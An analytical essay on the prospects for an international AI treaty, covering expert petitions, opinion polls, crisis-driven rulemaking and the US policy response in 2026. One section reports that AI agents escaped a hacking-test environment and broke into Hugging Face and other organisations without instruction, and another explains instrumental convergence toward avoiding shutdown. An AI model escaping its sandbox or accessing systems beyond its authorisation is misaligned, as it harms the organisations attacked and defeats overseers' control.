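The advocates are right that the lack of a finished text is no reason to refuse talks. The larger obstacle to an AI treaty is that governments don't yet share the goal. The White House doesn't accept that anyone should stop companies from building more capable systems, and no wording on compute thresholds would resolve that disagreement.

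### The trouble with studying successes

The list of favourable conditions comes from looking at treaties that succeeded, which can mislead. Suppose governments consider 100 treaties and adopt 20. If 16 of the 20 adopted treaties and 64 of the 80 others had strong support from experts and the public, then treaties had a 20% chance of adoption with or without that support. Looking only at the adopted treaties would make support seem essential, because 80% of them had it.

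Nobody has a complete list of treaties that people wanted but governments never adopted, but a comparison within the test-ban talks gets around part of this problem. In the summer of 1963, the same leaders, with the same public opinion and the same memory of the Cuban missile crisis, could have signed either a complete ban or a partial one, and they signed the partial one. Support was the same for both, so it can't explain the choice, but inspections and the demands of the weapons laboratories can. The comparison between the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols is looser, but it suggests that cost mattered more than the strength of scientific agreement.

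Not every condition on the list is necessary for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the landmine treaty went ahead without the United States. Strong support may not be necessary either. In 1971 the superpowers signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. Few people had campaigned for it, and neither country much wanted to put weapons there.

Support seems to have helped most by making the dangerous activity harder to continue at home. Arthur Dean, who negotiated for Kennedy in Geneva, believed that public hostility would force the United States to stop atmospheric tests within four years even without a treaty. If he was right, Kennedy gave up tests that the United States would have had to stop anyway, and got the Soviet Union to give them up too. The American ban on CFCs in aerosols had a similar effect, because once American companies had lost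 that market, the US government wanted European companies to face the same rule.

AI campaigners could follow the same route by first winning a domestic law that stops American companies from doing something profitable and dangerous. Those companies would then have a reason to want their Chinese competitors bound by the same rule. The frontier AI laws in California and New York are light and have created little of this pressure so far.

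## How firm expert and public support is

If few experts or voters want an AI treaty, governments that don't pursue one are not ignoring much support. People can fear AI without wanting international rules, and support for such rules can fade once people hear the drawbacks. Expert statements and opinion polls show widespread worry about AI, and the polls also show solid support for domestic safety rules, but the evidence that people want a treaty is much weaker.

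### What experts have signed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify how to reduce the risk, so a signatory could want a treaty, a national law or only more research. The company heads could also keep building larger models without contradicting it.

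At least one prominent Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, signed both this statement and an earlier open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in finding Chinese allies.

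The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such systems would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement doesn't mention a treaty or who should impose the ban, although a worldwide ban is hard to imagine without an agreement between states.

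In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of large American AI laboratories signed a letter asking for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. "Coordination" could mean a treaty, shared testing standards or a voluntary pause. The signatories know these systems better than almost anyone, but because employees chose whether to sign, the letter can't show what share of their colleagues agrees.

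More insiders spoke out in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. People who share this judgment of the danger still disagree about what governments should do.

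The clearest expert demand for an agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those limits. They gave examples but left governments to choose the limits. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

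### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys are a better guide than petitions to what the whole field thinks. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more. Yet about two-thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly.

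The researchers were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current pace. Around 70% wanted more safety research. Many researchers evidently thought that AI carried a serious risk of catastrophe but still did not want to delay it.

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a March 2025 report. About 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until people could fully control it. Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of American AI experts found more support for ordinary regulation. About 56% worried more that the government would do too little in regulating AI than that it would go too far, almost the same share as among the public.

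None of these three surveys measured support for a treaty. All of them came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and researchers may have changed their minds since then. For now, the claim that most AI experts want a treaty is based on petitions.

Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The experts who worried least also tended to know least about such arguments. That could mean the arguments convince people who study them, or that people who already worry are more likely to study them.

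### Experts who reject the warning or the remedy

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models can't plan properly or understand the physical world. He expects human-level AI to need different designs, and thinks engineers could build in limits on what those systems may do. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to argue that language models can't cause serious trouble on their own, but they don't settle whether such models can reach human-level intelligence or whether LeCun's designs would be controllable.

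In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more directly to the remedy. They argue that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy, which gives institutions time to adapt. They oppose restricting who may build advanced AI because the knowledge spreads easily, enforcement would be intrusive, and concentrating AI in a few hands would mean a single failure could do more damage. They would rather strengthen the things AI might attack, such as computer networks. Their case is weakest if a single system could do irreversible harm before those defences were ready.

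Other critics want strict rules for different reasons. In reply to the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that talk of hypothetical superintelligence distracts from harm that companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They might support a treaty on those problems but see little use for one on extinction. The French company Mistral rejects a pause. According to Clubic, it accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Mistral competes with both companies, so it would benefit if governments believed this.

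The people who signed the AI statements are not an epistemic community by Peter Haas's definition. They share a fear, and some also want to slow AI development, but they have not agreed on a policy.

### What the public says about rules

Americans support domestic safety rules by large margins. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

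A week later, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held this view. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

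Support for international rules is lower. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare et al., 2025) describes a 2023 poll in which American voters heard arguments for both national and international regulation. About 41% preferred international regulation, 24% preferred national regulation, and about a third chose neither. For military uses of AI, 60% preferred international regulation.

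The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 55% supported international coordination on AI standards and 26% opposed it. This was the least popular of 15 measures among both Democrats and Republicans. The question was about coordination with allies, so it doesn't show how many Americans would accept a treaty with China.

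Americans also seem unsure whom to trust. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 who should manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. The question was about running AI systems, so the answers are indirect evidence of whom people want to regulate them.

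The survey also shows that national rivalry and international cooperation appeal to some of the same people. About 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. Each extra point on that scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 18%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 26%.

European opinion is less settled. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries in which 35% of respondents in continental Europe thought AI was already harming society, compared with 50% in the United States and 46% in Britain. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral answers about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

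### An experiment in six countries, including China

Public polling on AI in China is rare, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*. This makes an experiment in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* unusually useful. Between June and August 2024, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China.

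They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. Every proposal for governing AI internationally had four features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part, out of 195 | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who writes the proposal | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
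| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Focus | User data, jobs, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general |

There were 480 possible proposals. Wide participation had the strongest effect on people's choices. In every country, people also preferred proposals led by the UN, and they generally favoured some form of enforcement. This partly contradicts the idea that citizens will reject anything that limits national sovereignty. The American government's dislike of UN oversight doesn't seem to come from the American public.

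The effects were modest, however. A feature that made no difference would appear in the chosen proposal half the time, and most features stayed within a few percentage points of that. When people rated proposals separately, no more than about half of any subgroup supported at least four of the six they saw. Proposals about user data did best in the experiment, although people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main worries. The researchers had no firm explanation for this mismatch.

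The experiment also left out the features that make real treaties difficult. No proposal stated a cost or named a rival that had refused to join. People had to pick one proposal from each pair, so their choices show which treaty they preferred, not whether they wanted one at all. Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a pollster.

Experiments on climate treaties fill some of the gap. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran a similar experiment in four Western countries for a 2013 article and included household costs. Higher costs clearly reduced support, while wider participation and small penalties for cheating increased it. In 2014, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked how people in 26 countries would respond to what other countries did. Few wanted their own country to cut emissions only if others did the same, but many supported sanctions on polluters. If people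 think about AI in the same way, a rival's refusal might reduce the public's support less than the government's. But people might feel more threatened by a rival with more advanced AI than by one with more coal plants.

### How much support survives a trade-off

Respondents can easily say yes when a poll offers only one proposal. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans.

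The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between two options at a time. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Support was two-thirds lower even though the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the choice was between the standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation.

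In the hypothetical legislature of 100 members, supporters of a strict cap and supporters of audits each blocked the other's treaty. The institute's results suggest the public is less divided, since standards won every contest that included them. Most people who would vote for a ban seem to be voting against an unregulated industry and would accept a weaker measure.

The British firm Public First (not the American campaign network of the same name) conducted a poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September. It asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries to choose between pausing advanced AI to reduce the risks and continuing for significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește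 la nivel global* describes support for a pause as both a majority and "about half", but "about half" is more accurate.

Competition reduces support further in some countries. About 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept their country falling behind if its AI were safer. Clubic reported that 42.6% of people in France would accept this and 40.2% would not, with 50.3% of men and 31% of women preferring to stay in the race. Nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind even if that meant taking risks.

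| Choice put to respondents | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down (US, Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | 9% |
| A pause and a superintelligence ban, with no alternative offered (US, Common Dreams) | 68% | 25% |
| A ban on more powerful AI instead of no regulation (US, AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| International coordination on standards (US, AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 26% |
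| A pause instead of further benefits (six countries, Irtafax) | 45–51% | 31–40% |
| Falling behind in return for safer AI (France, Clubic) | 43% | 40% |
| A ban on more powerful AI instead of mandatory standards (US, AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |

These polls used different samples and questions, so only the large differences between rows are informative. Support for safety standards hardly falls when people hear that AI will develop more slowly. Support for a pause drops to about half when people have to give up benefits, and only a minority favors a ban when standards are also an option.

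American voters may be more willing than French ones to give up a lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. The firm works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups. The result weakens the argument that American leaders refuse limits because voters demand victory over China, but it doesn't show what voters would say after a campaign in which one party accused the other of surrendering to Beijing.

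Expected effects on jobs can also change support for AI regulation. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, gave people in 11 countries different accounts of how AI would affect employment. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when companies cut jobs without earning extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules overall, but the accounts changed opinions across the political spectrum. A government that promised new jobs from AI could therefore reduce public demand for regulation without making the technology safer.

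Some results even reverse from one poll to another. The AI Policy Institute found that older voters were more worried about AI than young ones, 73% against 41%, while the Los Angeles Times article reports that people under 30 are more concerned than those over 60. The questions differed, and the institute recruited volunteers from online panels, where results for small age groups are especially unreliable. Planning a campaign's strategy around either result would be risky.

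### How much voters care

AI has ranked very low when people say, unprompted, what matters to them. In 2025 only about 1% of Americans named it when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Pew's list of 24 national problems that February did not include it. AI has become more prominent since then, and data centres were an issue in several contests in the 2026 midterms. In June 2026, 74% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without caring much about AI themselves.

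A minority can have more influence than a majority if it cares more about the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and divides over international AI rules as the institute's sample did, with 55,000 in favour and 26,000 against. If 2% of the supporters vote on this issue alone, a candidate who backs the rules gains 1,100 votes. If 10% of the opponents do so, perhaps because local jobs depend on AI, she loses 2,600. She would win more votes by opposing the rules, even though supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one.

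These percentages are invented, and the result would reverse if the supporters were the ones who cared. The nuclear freeze movement had large majorities and committed activists, and still failed to win its main demand. On AI, neither party has much of a reputation to defend. The Los Angeles Times article reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage on the issue, so a voter who did care might not know which one to reward.

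### When people misjudge what others want

Support can also fail to influence policy because people underestimate it. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. Some 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it, but on average people guessed that 43% of their compatriots would. They underestimated the true share in every country.

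Researchers call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but believe most others don't. It can sustain itself, because people who think they are alone keep quiet. In the same survey, people who expected others to contribute were more willing to contribute themselves. But answering the question didn't commit anyone to pay. If many of the 69% would refuse when actually asked for the money, the guess of 43% might be closer to how people would behave.

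Politicians make similar mistakes. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state-level politicians what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians in both parties thought voters were much more conservative than they were, and Republicans overestimated by more. One likely reason is that conservative citizens contacted their legislators more often. Letters to Congress about the 1963 test ban were misleading in the same way, because opposition was far more common in them than in the polls.

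Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior aides in Congress, who advise members on how to vote, badly misjudged public opinion. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups made larger errors. The study had only about 100 respondents, so its exact numbers are uncertain, and aides who often meet business groups may already have differed from the others. A later study by Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland overestimated how right-wing their voters were.

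Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study on AI. The same thing could happen, since AI companies have many lobbyists and legislators rarely hear from ordinary voters about frontier models. But newspapers have reported the AI polls widely, and the White House almost certainly knows that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Politicians could also overestimate support for a treaty by assuming that the 86% who want safety standards all want one. And a senator may understand public opinion correctly, knowing that voters favour international rules but don't care much about them.

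### Legislators who discuss the danger

Campaigners point to growing interest among legislators. By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress (21 Democrats and 18 Republicans) had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. The 2026 count comes from the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on the subject and has an interest in showing momentum, but the statements are public, so others can check them.

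The number rose from five members of Congress in early 2023 to 39 by mid-2026, doubling about every 13 months. This is rapid growth, although 39 members are just 7% of Congress. Some campaigners say that the number doubles every five and a half months, but that can't be true of the whole period, because it would have passed 700 by mid-2026 and Congress has only 535 members.

By December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament had backed a ControlAI statement asking the government for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Parliament could pass such rules without a treaty. ControlAI uses the signatures to show donors and other politicians that its campaign works. Signing requires little of a member, and nobody has yet had to vote on a bill that would impose the rules.

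Heads of government are also paying attention. At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the response an inspiring "groundswell", but President Trump again rejected international governance of AI.

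## Whether a crisis turns support into binding rules

Many people expect a serious incident to persuade governments to accept an AI treaty, even if they agree that governments have strong reasons to refuse one now. A disaster could suddenly draw attention to AI, make leaders revise their estimates of the danger and give rivals a shared fear. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis and the CFC limits followed the discovery of the ozone hole, but diplomats had already been negotiating for years in both cases, so neither shows that a crisis can produce a treaty without that preparation.

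### The argument for preparing in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 Chatham House paper, argues that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction hurts governments and companies too much to ignore. It relies on the idea of a focusing event, a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and attention. After such a shock, leaders have days to decide instead of years, a few officials gain the authority to act, and objectors find it harder to hold out. The opportunity is brief because attention fades and interest groups regroup.

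The paper compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered bank failures at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the tougher bank capital rules known as Basel III. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its defences afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 did far more harm than either, yet governments argued over its origin, blamed each other and failed to coordinate.

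The paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem and it hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the crisis occurs in a field where people respect technical experts and an existing institution can take charge.

This is better evidence that crises lead to coordination than that they lead to treaties. Basel III binds banks only where national regulators put it into law, and the Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations. The international norms on cyberattacks that the paper connects with WannaCry are also voluntary, and governments had agreed on them in 2015, two years before the attack. So even the paper's best case, the financial crisis, did not produce the kind of binding agreement that campaigners want for AI.

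The paper mostly advises preparing before a crisis. It says governments should draft treaties now that settle the main duties and include optional parts they can adapt to whatever happens. They should also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and decide in advance what would trigger temporary powers to demand data or restrict a system. Courts and legislatures would supervise those powers. Companies should build in ways to shut down their models and share information about failures. The paper also recommends diplomatic back-channels and joint investigations, so that governments can agree on what caused an incident before blaming each other.

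In *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the legal scholar Truby proposes something similar under the United Nations, with agreed warning signs and a single authorised channel for communication and containment.

The paper's example of a ready-made text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. The United States and others had drafted it years before enough governments would accept it. No sudden crisis preceded the amendment, so it provides little evidence about crises. It does suggest that a draft is useful whenever politics shifts, which is a good reason to write one.

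### The case against waiting

Campaigners object that the next incident could be one from which nobody recovers. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that people can't assume their past luck will hold with a technology beyond their control.

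The strength of this objection depends on how often alarming incidents occur and how often they lead to effective rules. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of an incident large enough to alarm governments, and a 2% chance each year of an irreversible disaster. If every alarming incident led immediately to effective rules, the disaster would come first about 9% of the time. If only one in four did, it would come first about 29% of the time. Negotiations also take time. If they lasted eight years after an incident that eventually led to rules, the same annual risk would add about a 15% chance of disaster during that period.

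Expecting one incident in four to produce binding rules may be optimistic, because people can draw other lessons from a disaster. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, and governments would probably turn to AI for a vaccine. A cyberattack might persuade governments to buy AI defences. If an enemy state carried out the attack, people would direct most of their anger at that state. A series of small incidents could also get people used to each new level of harm.

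The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chatham House's researchers call their approach second-best and want most of the work done before a crisis. Campaigners also make use of alarming events when they happen. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti calls the outcry over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a "prime opportunity" to start work on an international ban. His group, ControlAI, had already shown a draft bill to congressional offices, much as the Chatham House paper recommends.

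Chatham House's researchers and Miotti disagree about whether governments will accept strict limits before a disaster happens. The researchers think the present balance of interests makes that almost impossible. Miotti points to existing political support, and some legislators share his urgency. After Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

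### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The other sets out how states ask for and offer help. The notification treaty took effect that October because it needed the consent of only three states.

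The negotiators could move quickly because the IAEA had already produced voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. It published them in 1984 and 1985, and government experts turned them into two draft treaties in about four weeks in the summer of 1986.

The new duties also required states to give up little except some privacy and pride. The Soviet Union wanted to repair the damage its silence had done. The treaty needed no inspectors, since other countries' radiation monitors would reveal an accident that a state hadn't reported. It also let states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

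Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how reactors are run, until June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Countries with large nuclear industries had regarded safety as a national responsibility. By 1994 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments were worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors, so Chernobyl was only part of the reason for its adoption. The convention requires members to keep their regulators separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to submit safety reports for other members to review. It sets no detailed technical standards and has no penalties. A country with an unsafe reactor must improve it or close it as soon as practical, but may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account.

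A second disaster did little to strengthen these rules. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have extended safety goals for new reactors to existing ones. The United States and Russia were among its opponents, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Three of the four conditions in the Chatham House paper were present after Fukushima (an obvious cause, an expert field and an institution ready to act), but they were not enough to overcome objections to a costly rule.

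### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Estimates of the excess deaths that followed range from 19 million to 36 million, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, missed their May 2024 deadline, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

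The WHO pandemic agreement asks countries to prepare for pandemics, protect health workers and cooperate on research. It gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Negotiators left the hardest issue to an annex, which is to settle what countries receive in return for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries feared that they would share samples and then be among the last to get vaccines, as many were in 2021. Countries with large drug companies were reluctant to bind those companies in advance. Under the outline in the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

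No country can sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. Negotiators were still working on it in March 2026, two months before they were due to present it. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the negotiations in early 2025 and WHO in January 2026.

Governments moved somewhat faster where binding rules already existed. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, and added a new top level of alert. The changes took effect in September 2025 for all members except those that had rejected them, including the United States.

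| Agreement | Time from crisis to adoption | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification and assistance treaties | 5 months | Warn other countries and arrange help |
| Amended health regulations | 4 years | Report and respond to outbreaks under stricter rules |
| Pandemic Agreement | 5 years | Prepare for pandemics; terms for sharing vaccines left to an annex |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Meet general safety duties and report to other members |

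The Chatham House paper blames the poor response to COVID-19 on mistrust, national rivalry and WHO's weakness. These were real obstacles, but the type of obligation also seems to have mattered. After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly on warnings and assistance. They took years to agree on rules that would change how a national industry operates or who gets scarce supplies, and they weakened those rules along the way. Some parties still stand to lose from such rules after a crisis, and the public has usually stopped paying attention by the time negotiators reach the difficult clauses.

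An AI treaty could follow the same pattern. Governments might soon accept a duty to report serious incidents, while a limit on training would still face the objections that stop it now.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. OpenAI reported further unauthorised activity in September.

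The American government had begun to respond to dangerous AI capabilities before the break-ins. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it was so good at cyberattacks. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary reviews of new models before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a weaker version called Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

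| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US reviews of frontier models before release | Voluntary |
| June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding under US law |
| 8 September | British bill to ban superintelligence | Proposal |
| September | US Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the July break-in | Gathers evidence; makes no rules |
| 29 September | White House Accord with six companies | Voluntary |
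| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation of AI companies | Could lead to binding orders against particular companies |
| 3 December | First deadlines under the Accord | Voluntary |

The export controls were the most forceful of these measures, and they came before the break-ins. They restricted who could use an American model but left companies free to build a stronger one. They suggest that the administration will quickly override a company when it sees a threat to national security, but they are poor evidence that it would accept limits on development.

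The trade commission's investigation is also hard to attribute to the July incident. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The White House Accord is a clearer response. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies promised to adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. On the day of the signing, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. The White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

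On 3 December the task force met the companies and set deadlines for four goals that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as central. According to the White House's statement, as reported by CNA, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

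The controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what happened in July. But the companies will set their own standards and hire their own auditors. They have also promised to monitor "critical areas" that nobody had fully defined by 4 December, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor.

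Other governments mostly made statements and proposals. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Britain also made its G20 proposal in November, and the United States and China set up their incident channel. After the UN meetings in September, Aguirre welcomed leaders' calls for coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions.

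### A fair test of the crisis view

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident, but by early December, almost five months after the July break-in at Hugging Face, they had adopted none in response. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe, while the AI agents did limited damage, mostly to companies. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA with draft rules ready to use. The break-in did not meet the Chatham House paper's conditions for a productive crisis, so the lack of a treaty is only weak evidence against the paper.

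Government and industry positions did change. Miotti reports that by September 2026 Vice-President Vance, who had made light of safety worries at the Paris summit, was telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. The US government had moved from voluntary reviews in June to a broader set of voluntary controls with dates attached, which made the promises more specific but no more legally binding.

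The view that a crisis leads to binding rules can't be tested if its supporters can dismiss every incident that fails to produce them as too small. Supporters could make it testable by committing to a result and a date. A reasonable first test is whether, by the end of 2027, the United States and China both accept a binding duty to notify other governments of serious AI incidents. That deadline allows more than three times as long as the nuclear notification treaty took after Chernobyl, and the duty would be no more burdensome.

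Suppose someone thinks the crisis view has a 50% chance of being right. She puts the chance of such an agreement by that date at 40% if the view is right and 10% if it is wrong. An agreement would then raise her confidence in the view to 80%, but the lack of one would lower it only to 40%. If Congress turned the Accord's promises into law by the same date, that would support the narrower claim that crises produce binding national rules.

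Limits on what companies may train or release need a later deadline. The nuclear safety convention took eight years, and the same delay for AI would last until the middle of 2034. Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 can't wait that long, and so has reason to side with the campaigners even if the crisis view eventually proves correct.

A larger incident would be a much better test of whether crises produce binding rules. Suppose an AI system caused many deaths, or shut down essential services for days in both the United States and China, and both governments agreed on the cause. If they still had no binding duty to notify each other a year later, that would be strong evidence against the idea. If they accepted that duty and also agreed within two or three years to limits verified by inspection, they would have done more than governments did after Chernobyl or COVID-19.

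## Whether willing states can act without the unwilling

A government that stays out of a treaty has no legal duty to follow it, but the treaty may still change what that government does. Its army may give up a weapon that its allies have come to despise, or its companies may have to meet foreign rules to sell abroad. Willing states have written several weapons treaties without the major powers. Two of these, on landmines and nuclear weapons, have had very different results.

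### The landmine ban

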